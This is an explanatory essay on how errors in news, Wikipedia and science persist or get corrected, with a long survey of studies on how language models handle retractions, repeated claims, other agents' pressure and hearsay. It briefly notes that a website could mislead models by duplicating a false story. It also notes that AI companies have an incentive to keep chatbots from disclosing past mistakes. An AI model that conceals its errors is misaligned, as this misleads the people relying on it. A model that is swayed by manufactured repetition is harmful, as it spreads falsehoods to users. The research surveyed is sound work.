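Reuters decides whether to refile or correct a story based on how the error could affect readers. It refiles a story if "executive" is missing from someone's job title, but has to issue a correction if "not" is missing from "found not guilty". Almost every wrong number also needs a correction. The "official" label means that the source made the mistake, not Reuters, so a system that scores its sources could use the label to attribute the error correctly.

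Reuters forbids staff from overwriting a mistake with an update. After a correction, the next update gets a new story number, so the corrected version stays on clients' screens beside the newer one. Clients can then see that events have changed and that an earlier account was wrong. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew the same distinction for databases, between an update and a revision.

Other newsrooms are less strict. iMediaEthics' *Dallas Police Shootings* observes that outlets often update a story that was wrong without issuing a correction, and praises NPR for promising both corrections and updates in its coverage of the 2016 attack on police officers. An editor quoted in Center for Journalism Ethics' *Correcting the record* doesn't want to call a change a correction if the facts have merely changed since publication, as they often do in crime reporting, because people already think poorly of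 journalists. The distinction is right, but concern about reputation also gives outlets a motive to present real mistakes as updates. The Associated Press limits this by requiring the word "correction" for factual errors and ruling out softer words such as "clarifies".

When a news agency kills (withdraws) a story, every copy has to be removed. Reuters sends clients a notice with the story's number and time of publication, the reason for the withdrawal, and whether a replacement is coming. The story disappears from the agency's own trading screens at the same moment. But Reuters can't delete anything from a client's website, so its staff have to contact online customers and ask them to remove the story.

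In July 2011, a Reuters column claimed that Rupert Murdoch's News Corp had received $4.8 billion in tax refunds, when it had paid that much in tax. Reuters sent its clients a kill notice, but the column stayed on Reuters' own website for another couple of hours, according to The Baron's *Reuters changes kill rule after embarrassing error* (2011). Reuters then decided to post a notice at the top of a faulty column at the same time as it alerted clients, and to have an editor strike through the wrong passage so that readers could still see it.

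The site also had two copies of the column, one that editors had published and one that software had posted automatically. According to Poynter (2011), this was one reason editors missed a reader's comment pointing out the error. The new rule couldn't apply to the automatic copies, because Reuters could delete them but not edit them.

If a newsroom only deletes a wrong post, new readers won't see the error, but people who already read it won't learn that it was wrong. The Associated Press' *Social Media Guidelines* (2022) therefore require staff to remove the post, acknowledge the removal, and publish a corrected version where appropriate. When Reuters accidentally publishes something before an agreed release time, it forbids staff to delete the material, because deletion would give clients who had already read it an unfair advantage over those who hadn't.

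Newsrooms also disagree about whether a correction should repeat the mistake. NHPBS's *What happens when a mistake is made?* contrasts Reuters, which leaves the mistake out, with the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, which include it so that readers can judge it for themselves. However, several model notices in Reuters' own policy do include the mistake, such as one that changes a month "to June instead of July". The fuller notice is much more useful to an AI system that has stored the old claim, because a notice like "This article misstated a date" doesn't identify which date to change.

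### How many errors do newspapers correct?

The best available evidence suggests that newspapers correct very few of their mistakes. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, asked people who had been sources for newspaper articles to check those articles for errors. In a study published in 2005, he surveyed 4,800 sources from 14 American newspapers, and they found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. Some of these were complaints about emphasis or missing context. In 2007 Maier found that ten newspapers had corrected fewer than 2% of the 1,220 stories in which sources had identified factual errors.

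Most of the sources who noticed a mistake had never told the newspaper, so many editors didn't know about it. Many of the errors were small, and a source can be wrong about what is an error. The figures also come from printed newspapers of about twenty years ago. Websites are easier to correct, but also easier to change without telling readers. Even if the correction rate is now several times higher, most errors remain uncorrected.

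The lack of a correction is therefore very weak evidence that an article is right. Suppose that 50 of a newspaper's 100 articles contain an error, and that it corrects one of them. Of the 99 articles without a correction, 49 are still wrong, so the error rate among them is about 49.5%, compared with 50% for all the articles. An AI system that waits for a correction before it doubts a stored claim will usually never see one, even if the claim is wrong.

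Published corrections may not reach the people who saw the error. The New York Times began collecting its corrections on page A2 in 1972, according to the Online News Association's *Corrections*, and other newspapers followed. Regular readers could find them there, but online readers arrive at single articles through links and may never come back. The American Press Institute recommends helping a correction spread the same way the mistake did.

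Corrections can spread far less than the rumors they address, as happened after the Boston Marathon bombing. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, a 2014 study by Kate Starbird and colleagues, examined three false rumors that spread on Twitter after the attack. Tweets spreading one of them, that a young girl had died while running the race, outnumbered corrections by about 44 to one. The study counted tweets, not readers, so it can't show how many people saw both, but at that ratio many must have seen only the rumor.

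Outlets don't gain much from correcting themselves, either. Trusting News, which advises newsrooms, cites research in which fewer than half of American adults thought that journalists admit their mistakes even some of the time. More corrections ought to improve that impression, but the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues found that retractions lowered people's trust in the outlet while making their beliefs more accurate. According to the American Press Institute, reporters may also hide errors if they fear punishment for admitting them. AI companies have similar incentives, because a chatbot that discloses its past mistakes unprompted may seem less reliable than one that doesn't.

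### Rules for text that AI writes

News organizations now apply their existing checks to material from AI systems. The Associated Press's first rules on generative AI, from 2023, treated AI output as unvetted source material, so journalists had to verify any fact they got from ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. The agency also barred staff from using such tools to produce text for publication. Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* made AP journalists responsible for the accuracy of what they share.

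The 2026 version permits more uses of AI. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use it to do early research, translate, transcribe and summarize documents, and to help with headlines and story summaries. AI still may not replace original reporting, source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

Rules elsewhere are similar, though they differ on what readers should be told. The German news agency dpa (2026) forbids reporting that comes solely from AI, requires a final human review, and generally bans AI-generated photos and videos in news. In November 2026 the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun adopted rules that sort the uses of AI into support, organization and generation. It will tell readers when generation plays a large part, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明*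 (2026). Reuters promises to disclose work done primarily or solely by AI, but its head of AI strategy, Jane Barrett, questions when smaller uses become relevant, since journalists don't disclose using Excel for calculations. The BBC gave AI more attention in the editorial guidelines that took effect in September 2025, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

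A human reviewer who checks only whether an AI summary makes sense will catch a garbled sentence but probably miss a wrong figure in a fluent one. To catch the figure, the reviewer has to compare the summary with the original document, which takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

Automation is safer when the source is a single authoritative document. Reuters has long used it to produce headlines from company results and central bank statements, and more recently added an AI tool, as Roush reports in *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (2026). A company's own press release is the right source for the profit it announced, so the main risk is misreading it. Reuters has also prepared for worse errors, and one of the model notices in its corrections policy warns clients that an automated alert about a central bank raising interest rates was a mistake and that the bank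 had made no announcement. The office responsible for such an alert can publish this warning immediately, but leaves the alert in place until a regional desk withdraws it.

Newsroom AI policies handle invented facts better than slanted presentation. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of the research, finds that the policies focus on disclosure, human supervision and verifying output, and are poorly equipped to handle subtle biases in tools bought from other companies. For example, a reviewer can check every statement in an AI summary against the source and still not notice that the summary left out an accused person's denial.

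## How long do early errors last once they are written down?

Newspapers leave most of their errors uncorrected, so it is hard to measure how long a typical one lasts. Wikipedia is easier to study because it keeps old versions of its articles. A researcher can use them to work out how long a false claim stayed in an article.

### Hoax articles

In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) measured how long 21,218 hoaxes survived on English Wikipedia, each a whole article about something that didn't exist. Since November 2007, trusted volunteers have looked over new articles, usually within an hour, in a process called patrol. Kumar and colleagues counted an article as a hoax if it went through patrol, an editor flagged it as a suspected hoax, and editors then agreed to delete it. They measured survival from patrol to the flag.

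Editors flagged 90% of hoaxes within an hour of patrol and 92% within a day, but only 96% within a month, and about 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived the first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year.

Some long-lasting Wikipedia hoaxes were elaborate. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", which never happened, held "good article" status for about five years before someone exposed it in 2012. Other hoaxes may have lasted because few people saw them. Those that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day, although 24 hoaxes had more than 10,000 views in total.

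Readers don't necessarily check what they read. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, but the hoax was usually the longer one. A program that also used the author's editing history and the links between articles got 86% of the same pairs right.

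### Does age show that a claim is true?

We can use these figures to estimate how much evidence an article's age provides. Suppose 2% of new articles are hoaxes and every genuine article survives. Then 2,000 out of 100,000 new articles are hoaxes. The last column of the table adds 100 more that nobody ever finds.

| Time since patrol | Hoaxes left, out of 2,000 | Share of surviving articles that are hoaxes | Share with 100 more that nobody finds |
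|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 2% | 2.1% |
| An hour | 200 | 0.20% | 0.31% |
| A day | 160 | 0.16% | 0.26% |
| A week | 120 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| A month | 80 | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| A year and a day | 29 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

The longer an article survives, the more likely it is to be genuine, but surviving the first day is stronger evidence than surviving the year after it. By Bayes' rule, surviving the first day multiplies the odds that an article is genuine by 12.5, and surviving another year multiplies them by 5.6. An AI system that gave articles credit in proportion to their age would wrongly give the year 365 times as much credit as the day.

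The last column matters because Kumar and colleagues could count only the hoaxes that editors eventually found, and there were certainly others. When they ran their program on Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur. An editor confirmed that the article was a hoax and deleted it after it had survived for six years and 11 months. With 100 undiscovered hoaxes, the share could not fall below about 0.1%, however old the articles became.

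The calculation also assumes that every article receives average attention. If nobody has opened a page since its first day, ten more years add nothing to the evidence for it. A system would learn more from how many people had a reason and the means to check a claim than from the claim's age. The calculation also assumes that genuine articles always survive, but editors sometimes delete them, which makes survival slightly weaker evidence.

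### False sentences in real articles

A false sentence in a genuine article is harder to study, because Wikipedia has no label that marks one sentence as a hoax. The philosopher P.D. Magnus got around this by planting errors. In November and December 2007, Magnus added 36 small, invented statements about philosophers to see how quickly editors would correct them. Within 48 hours, editors had removed 15 and flagged three more, but 18 were untouched. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2008) reports the experiment, and *Fibs in the Wikipedia* contains the raw data.

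Half of the false sentences survived two days, while only 8% of hoax articles survived the first day after patrol. The sample of sentences is small, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. If it is about half, surviving two days only doubles the odds that a new sentence is true.

Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia* reports that when editors did respond, they were fast, with a median response time of two and a quarter hours. They removed a story about Hegel running naked through a foyer while chanting the Lord's Prayer, but left one in which the eighteenth-century philosopher Salomon Maimon died after a duel. The Maimon story was a more serious error because it gave a false cause of death, but it looked more like something an encyclopedia would contain.

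Editors found some of the errors together. One editor removed the false statements about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order Magnus had added them, and another did the same for three other philosophers. An editor who finds one bad edit can look up all other edits from the same account or address. Magnus had tried to avoid leaving such a trail, but Anderson reports that editors on "vandal patrol" still fixed 20% to 25% of the errors.

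This may explain why an earlier test went much better for Wikipedia. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports that Alexander Halavais, a professor, planted obscure errors, such as an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under*, and editors removed all of them within three hours. When one claim from a source turns out to be invented, an AI system should likewise recheck whatever else it took from that source.

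Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia and its community had changed. One reason may be that spotting false claims had not become easier. Anyone can recognize an obscenity, but an editor has to look something up to check a claim like the one nobody removed in 2007, that the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, invented a card game called Whistenschaft.

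### How a joke acquired sources

An error that lasts long enough can be repeated by other sources, which then appear to confirm it. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student added "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, as a private joke. By Wikipedia's own account, the invented nickname lasted for six years and spread to hundreds of websites, several newspapers, and books from a few university presses. Wikipedia later cited one of those newspapers as a source for the nickname.

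This is circular sourcing, which also helped mislead NPR about Gabrielle Giffords. Inverse describes another Wikipedia hoax. In 2011, a prankster credited a university friend, Alan MacMasters, with inventing the toaster and added a doctored photograph.

Citing a newspaper that took the nickname from Wikipedia makes the page look more reliable, but it adds no evidence, just as copied reports added none about the bridge. A system can often detect this circular sourcing by comparing dates. If every source that calls the coati a Brazilian aardvark was published after the July 2008 edit, they may all derive from one student's claim.

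Repetition can make a false nickname real, but it can't make most other false claims true, such as the claim that MacMasters invented the toaster. The claim that coatis were called Brazilian aardvarks was false when the student wrote it, but six years later some people did call them that.

Some hoaxers seem to create the supporting evidence themselves. Kumar and colleagues looked at articles whose titles had already appeared elsewhere on Wikipedia. For 24% of the successful hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the article, compared with under 5% for genuine articles. People who weren't logged in added 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes, but only 19% of those of genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the logged-out people who mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers.

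Hoaxes also tend to appear after public interest in a subject has risen. Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023), in *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, studied 83 known hoaxes. For each one, they measured traffic to the existing articles that it linked to, and calculated

(b − a) / (b + a)

where b is the median traffic in the week before the hoax appeared and a is the median in the week after. A positive result means that most of the attention came first. In 75 of the 83 cases, the hoax scored higher than the average genuine article from the same day. The mean difference was 0.123. If traffic around genuine articles were the same before and after, this would mean about 56 visits before a hoax for every 44 after it.

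The direction of this result is more convincing than its precision. The published confidence interval for the mean, from 0.1227 to 0.1234, is far too narrow for 83 hoaxes of which eight didn't fit the pattern. The sample is also unusual because it came from a list of hoaxes that had lasted more than a month or attracted press coverage. Still, the finding gives an AI system a reason to be more careful with new pages about a subject that has suddenly become popular. But Kumar and colleagues found that editors tended to catch hoaxes with more daily views slightly sooner.

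### Papers that journals have retracted

A scientific paper usually deserves more trust than a new Wikipedia article, but people keep using papers after journals retract them. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier research which found that other researchers cite a paper less often after its retraction but don't stop, and that most of the later citations are still positive. Retracted papers also turn up in policy documents and health-related reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. So Wikipedia's preference for medical reviews over single studies reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

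Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. The remaining 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. For the first two groups, a median of 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, passed from when the citation became a problem until an editor removed it or added a visible warning.

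It makes sense that correcting a citation to a retracted paper takes so much longer than catching a hoax. A volunteer checks a new article for problems, whereas a retraction is posted on a journal's website, perhaps years after anyone last thought about the citation. Wikipedia's RetractionBot compares the site's citations with a database of retractions and flags the matches. Editors tended to correct a citation sooner once the bot had flagged it.

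The 3.7 years would be shorter if Shi and colleagues had counted the bot's warnings as corrections. They didn't, because the bot puts them mainly in the reference list, where many readers never look. An AI system that reads the whole page could use these warnings, but one that retrieves only a paragraph from the main text would miss them.

Corrections took a median of 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch. Papers with more academic citations also took longer to correct. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that seems authoritative. If so, a paper's reputation can delay the correction of its errors even after the journal has withdrawn it.

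Laura Kurek, a researcher who was not involved in the study, told Retraction Watch that fewer than 0.1% of the 1.6 million scientific papers cited on Wikipedia had been retracted. Shi replied that this mostly shows how rare retractions are. Both points are fair, but a low overall rate doesn't help someone reading about a treatment whose main supporting study was fraudulent.

A retraction doesn't always mean that the findings are false. Thelwall and colleagues list plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations among the main causes, along with fraud and mistakes. If a journal retracts a paper because its authors had already published the same results elsewhere, a system can cite the earlier paper. If the data were invented, the system should stop relying on the result. It therefore needs to store the reason for each retraction.

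### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Scanning electron microscopy is a common way to produce detailed images of surfaces. "Vegetative electron microscopy" doesn't exist, but the phrase has appeared in about two dozen papers. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist noticed it in one of them and commented in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who also looks for fraudulent papers, then searched for the phrase and found it in more papers.

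The phrase probably has two origins. Gizmodo reports that software digitizing two papers from the 1950s misread their columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1044* adds that a Persian-English translation mistake reinforced the phrase in papers from 2017 and 2019. Many of the papers that Magazinov flagged had authors from Iran, which fits the translation explanation.

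Reviewers and editors at several journals let the phrase through. The publisher Elsevier defended its use in one paper, according to the title of Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Language models then learned the phrase from their training data, and tests showed that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could reproduce it. People who use such models to write papers may add the phrase to more of the literature, and later models may learn it from those papers.

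Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call the phrase a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove. A developer could filter out every document containing it, but they point out that this would also remove legitimate references, including their own article correcting the mistake.

"Nearly impossible" may be too strong for this phrase, because a developer who knows about it could train a model to recognize it as an error. Mistakes that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. This one was easy to trace because few people would write such a strange phrase by chance. A misread decimal point in the same papers could have spread just as far, and no search would have revealed the connection. Even the strange phrase isn't certain proof of copying, since the scanning error and the translation error could have produced it separately.

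### Do chatbots notice retractions?

A model that answers from its trained-in knowledge may never mention that a paper has been retracted. Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 widely discussed papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to judge the paper's quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers also turned findings from retracted papers into 61 simple claims and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes or otherwise positively two-thirds of the time.

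The model might have known about the retractions without mentioning them. Thelwall (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* by asking three open models directly about 161 of the retracted papers. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' cutoffs, and the models couldn't search. GPT-OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 12%. They often answered that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. All three were wrong about the same 125 papers, so asking a second or third model would have helped very little.

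When Thelwall gave the models titles and abstracts of papers from eight journals, only 28 of about 48,800 answers wrongly described a valid paper as retracted. But retractions are so rare that most warnings could still be wrong. If 34 of every 100,000 papers had been retracted, roughly the rate among papers cited on Wikipedia, a model with the average rates in these tests would flag about five of the 34, along with 57 valid papers. Thelwall also found that the models invented detailed retraction notices for valid papers, so a convincing explanation doesn't make a warning more reliable.

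In one test, chatbots were more likely to mistake a valid paper for a retracted one when its author had many other retractions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes the 2025 test, in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and 50 of his valid ones. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt. The chatbots may have been judging papers partly by their author. An author's record is a reasonable basis for choosing which papers to check first, but it is a poor guide to whether a journal has retracted a particular paper.

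Three months later, some chatbots answered that a paper was "worth double-checking" instead of giving a verdict. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. That seems a little harsh, because a warning that leads someone to look up the right paper would be useful. But such warnings would have to single out the retracted papers much better than these chatbots did.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots use retracted papers in their answers. For each of 93 retracted papers about stem cells, it asked the chatbots which study had reached the paper's conclusion. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, used a retracted paper in 74 answers and recognized the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and recognized the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers.

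The questions asked for a particular study, so naming the retracted paper was often correct. The failure was leaving out a warning that the paper had been retracted. ChatGPT did this in more than a third of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok did it in more than half. These rates would probably differ for ordinary questions, where a chatbot can choose among many papers.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use. Between June and September 2025, they asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted papers, ten of them heavily cited and five recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether it had been retracted, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers, while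 Claude did so for seven.

SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, three tools sold for research, never answered all five questions correctly for any paper. SciSpace included the retracted paper without a warning in its overview or list of articles in eight of 15 cases, while Microsoft Copilot did so in two. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on their own databases, which aren't regularly updated with new retractions. If that is right, a specialized collection of papers can be worse than an ordinary web search when a paper's status has changed.

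Under the strict scoring, a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted, and one wrong answer out of five counted as a failure. With only 15 papers, the difference between ChatGPT 5 and Claude means little, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The result for the three research tools is harder to dismiss because they all failed on every paper.

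*Dead Science Walking* proposes a simple way to measure this kind of failure in AI systems that do scientific research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the score as

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

A system that cites 500 papers, including one retracted paper with no warning, scores 0.998. A system that never checked for retractions could score just as high because retractions are so rare. The score is much more informative on contested subjects, where retracted papers are concentrated and a single one can change the answer.

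## How do current AI models treat new and conflicting claims?

A chatbot that searches the web often receives documents that contradict each other or what it learned in training. Researchers study how models handle these conflicts through controlled experiments and field audits. In the experiments, they invent the claims and change one detail at a time, which makes it easier to tell what changed an answer. In the audits, they question commercial chatbots about real news, which gives a better measure of how often real answers are wrong.

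### Who made the claim, and how often it appears

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models give some kinds of source more weight than others. It used fictional people, buildings and events, so the models could not already know the answers. Each model received two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose one answer. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each answer, first with no sources named and then with the tables attributed to a made-up government office, newspaper, social media account or private person. If naming a government office raised the probability of its answer from 50% to 60%, the office had a pull of 10 percentage points.

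The 13 models, all with downloadable weights, mostly agreed. They gave the most weight to government offices, then newspapers, and the least to private people and social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a sensible starting point, since a civil registry is usually a better source for a birth date than a stranger. But it would not have helped with the false report of Gabrielle Giffords' death, which came partly from government sources.

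Repeating a claim could reverse the ranking. In another test, a government office gave one answer and social media accounts gave the other. Schuster and colleagues presented the social media claim in three ways and measured how far the models' preference shifted compared with having one source on each side.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Once, with two accounts named as sources | 6 points |
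| Twice, with the same account named both times | 30 points |
| Twice, with a different account named each time | 34 points |

A second copy of one account's claim moved the models five times as far as the name of a second account did, which is nearly backwards because the copy adds no evidence. Whether the duplicate came from the same account or a second one, all 13 models switched from favoring the government office to favoring social media. A website could exploit this by publishing the same false story on several pages, even if the model can see that every copy has the same author.

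Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. They made a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and trained it to give the same answer when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. The training minimized

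0.2 × (change in answers without repetition) + 0.8 × (change in answers caused by repetition)

where both changes are measured from the original model's answers without repetition. The smaller term was there to stop the model from losing its source preferences along with its weakness for repetition.

The training worked fairly well when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating a claim with no source shifted the model's preference away from the government office by 45.9 points before training and 9.6 points afterwards, a reduction of 79%. However, the model's ordinary preference for a government office over no source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The training used only newspapers and private people as sources, so the model had applied what it learned to kinds of source it had not been trained on.

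The remedy is far from ready for a working search system. Schuster and colleagues tested it on one small model, which had to choose between two answers without reasoning first. They acknowledge that simply deleting the duplicate tables would have worked in their setting. Deletion would be less reliable on the web, where copies are often reworded and two similar stories may come from reporters who each went to the scene. The training also does not teach a model when agreement should count, which depends on whether the sources are independent.

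Agreement among other AI agents can also overturn an answer that a model consistently gets right. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights answered correctly 30 times out of 30. One question was who served as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 (Marcelo Viana). When the researchers added misleading context, such as a discussion in which other AI agents agreed on Jacob Palis, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Asking a model the same question many times is therefore a poor test of how well it will resist a false claim.

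Xu and colleagues propose also asking about related facts, such as other events in Viana's career. Their score is

(share of correct answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for related questions)

If a model always gets the main question right but answers two related questions correctly 90% and 40% of the time, the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4), so the score is 0.6. Under pressure from other agents, the Qwen3 model's accuracy dropped by 17.6% on facts in the top 35% by this score, and by 28.8% on facts in the bottom 35%. Related knowledge seems to give a little protection. These losses are far smaller than the one in the pilot study, so the pilot's fall to 33.8% shows a bad case rather than a typical one.

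### Reliable sources and popular ones

A model that favors newspapers over strangers may still be unable to tell a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 132 real news sites of varying popularity and reliability. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Haiti in 1984. They then told it that one of the sites had given a particular figure, and asked the question again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

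Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that a site's reliability made almost no difference to how far the models shifted in response to its claims. When a more reliable site and a less reliable one made the same claim, the models shifted further for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The size of the shift correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and slightly more with its popularity (0.07).

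When the models' original answer was wrong, they moved towards the truth in about a third of trials, moved away from it in another third, and did not move in the rest. They did better when their original answer was right, but how much better depended on the model. GPT-5 kept a correct answer against a false claim 92% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 53%.

Newer and larger models were better at judging whether a figure was plausible, but no better at judging the reliability of its source. GPT-5 scored highest on changing its answer more when a claim was closer to the truth, but its sensitivity to source reliability was about average. This is a particular problem for breaking news, because a model needs prior information about a subject to judge whether a figure is plausible. For a new event, it may have to rely mostly on the source.

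This is partly because models don't use the information they have about sources unless prompted. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately well with the sites' actual reliability (0.41), and the models' answers followed those ratings fairly closely (0.46). But because the ratings were often wrong, the correlation between the answers and actual reliability rose only to 0.09. Telling the models to combine old and new evidence following Bayes' rule also made them more sensitive to sources, but it led them to abandon too many correct answers.

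The test is somewhat artificial. The researchers assigned the false figures at random, so the reliable sites were wrong as often as the unreliable ones. Ignoring the source therefore did not reduce a model's accuracy, though on the real web it would reduce it a great deal. The models also had only the user's word for what a site said, but the results were similar when the researchers told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the site's statement.

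Models can also mistake the appearance of careful work for the real thing. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models an office conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In one example, the others' estimates averaged about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49%, with a margin of error from 48.97% to 49.03%. That range is impossible with a sample of 2,400, because it should be about four percentage points wide, not 0.06.

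Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model ignores the analyst and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. In the example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the range was suspiciously narrow, then settled on 52% to 55% anyway, an influence of between 0.8 and 0.9. Over all the trials in which the analyst stood alone, Claude Opus 4.5 gave impossible statistics an average influence of 0.67 and valid ones 0.68. A bare claim with no method or statistics had very little influence.

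When they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself, all six models identified the impossible range at least 95% of the time, though they were much worse at spotting an impossible probability in a marketing example. In the conversation, however, most of them seldom questioned the statistic, and when they did, they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical tests to apply. They concluded that it produced blanket skepticism, because any model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. Their figures for some models are more encouraging. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while the influence of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. The checklist helped Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen and OLMo the least,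 with almost no effect or even an increase in their reliance on the impossible figures. Also, nobody would normally know in advance which tests to list. It might be more practical to have a model review each source separately before combining them, since the models did well at reviewing individual sources. The reviewer would have to name a specific flaw, because the models also found something to criticize in every valid claim.

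### Hearsay and tone of voice

"The bridge has collapsed" and "someone said that the bridge has collapsed" should affect a listener differently. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested whether AI models treat such statements differently, using 15 combinations of a model and a way of running it. These included several recent models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Each test began with a short description of a photograph and a statement that might be true of it. The model estimated the probability that the statement was true. In separate requests, it estimated the probability again with an extra sentence that should raise or lower it. The extra sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang calculated how many percentage points the estimate moved in the expected direction.

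When the sentence was stated as fact, the estimates moved the right way on average in every configuration, by 16 to 29 points. Wording it as hearsay moved them 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the seven configurations where Jhang compared the two wordings case by case, hearsay also made more of the estimates move the wrong way. The table shows five of these seven configurations.

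| Model | Average movement, stated as fact | Reduction for hearsay | Wrong-way moves, stated as fact | Wrong-way moves, hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 points | 3.1 points | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 points | 4.8 points | 16.3% | 22.1% |
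| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 points | 0.9 points (may be chance) | 16.3% | 19.2% |

An anonymous remark thus had most of the effect of a stated fact on the models' estimates, and nearly four-fifths of it for GPT-6.1 Sol. That seems like a lot for a speaker the model knows nothing about, though people usually tell the truth about ordinary scenes. Jhang makes no claim about the right amount, because the test materials show only which way an estimate should move.

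Some of the wrong-way moves are strange. In one case, the photograph showed two college football players in a game, and according to the extra sentence, the players were all 10 years old. A Gemma 4 model began at 80%. It dropped to 0% when given the sentence as fact, but rose to 100% when told that someone had said it. The model could reasonably have ignored such an absurd rumor and stayed at 80%, but the rumor gave it no reason to become more certain.

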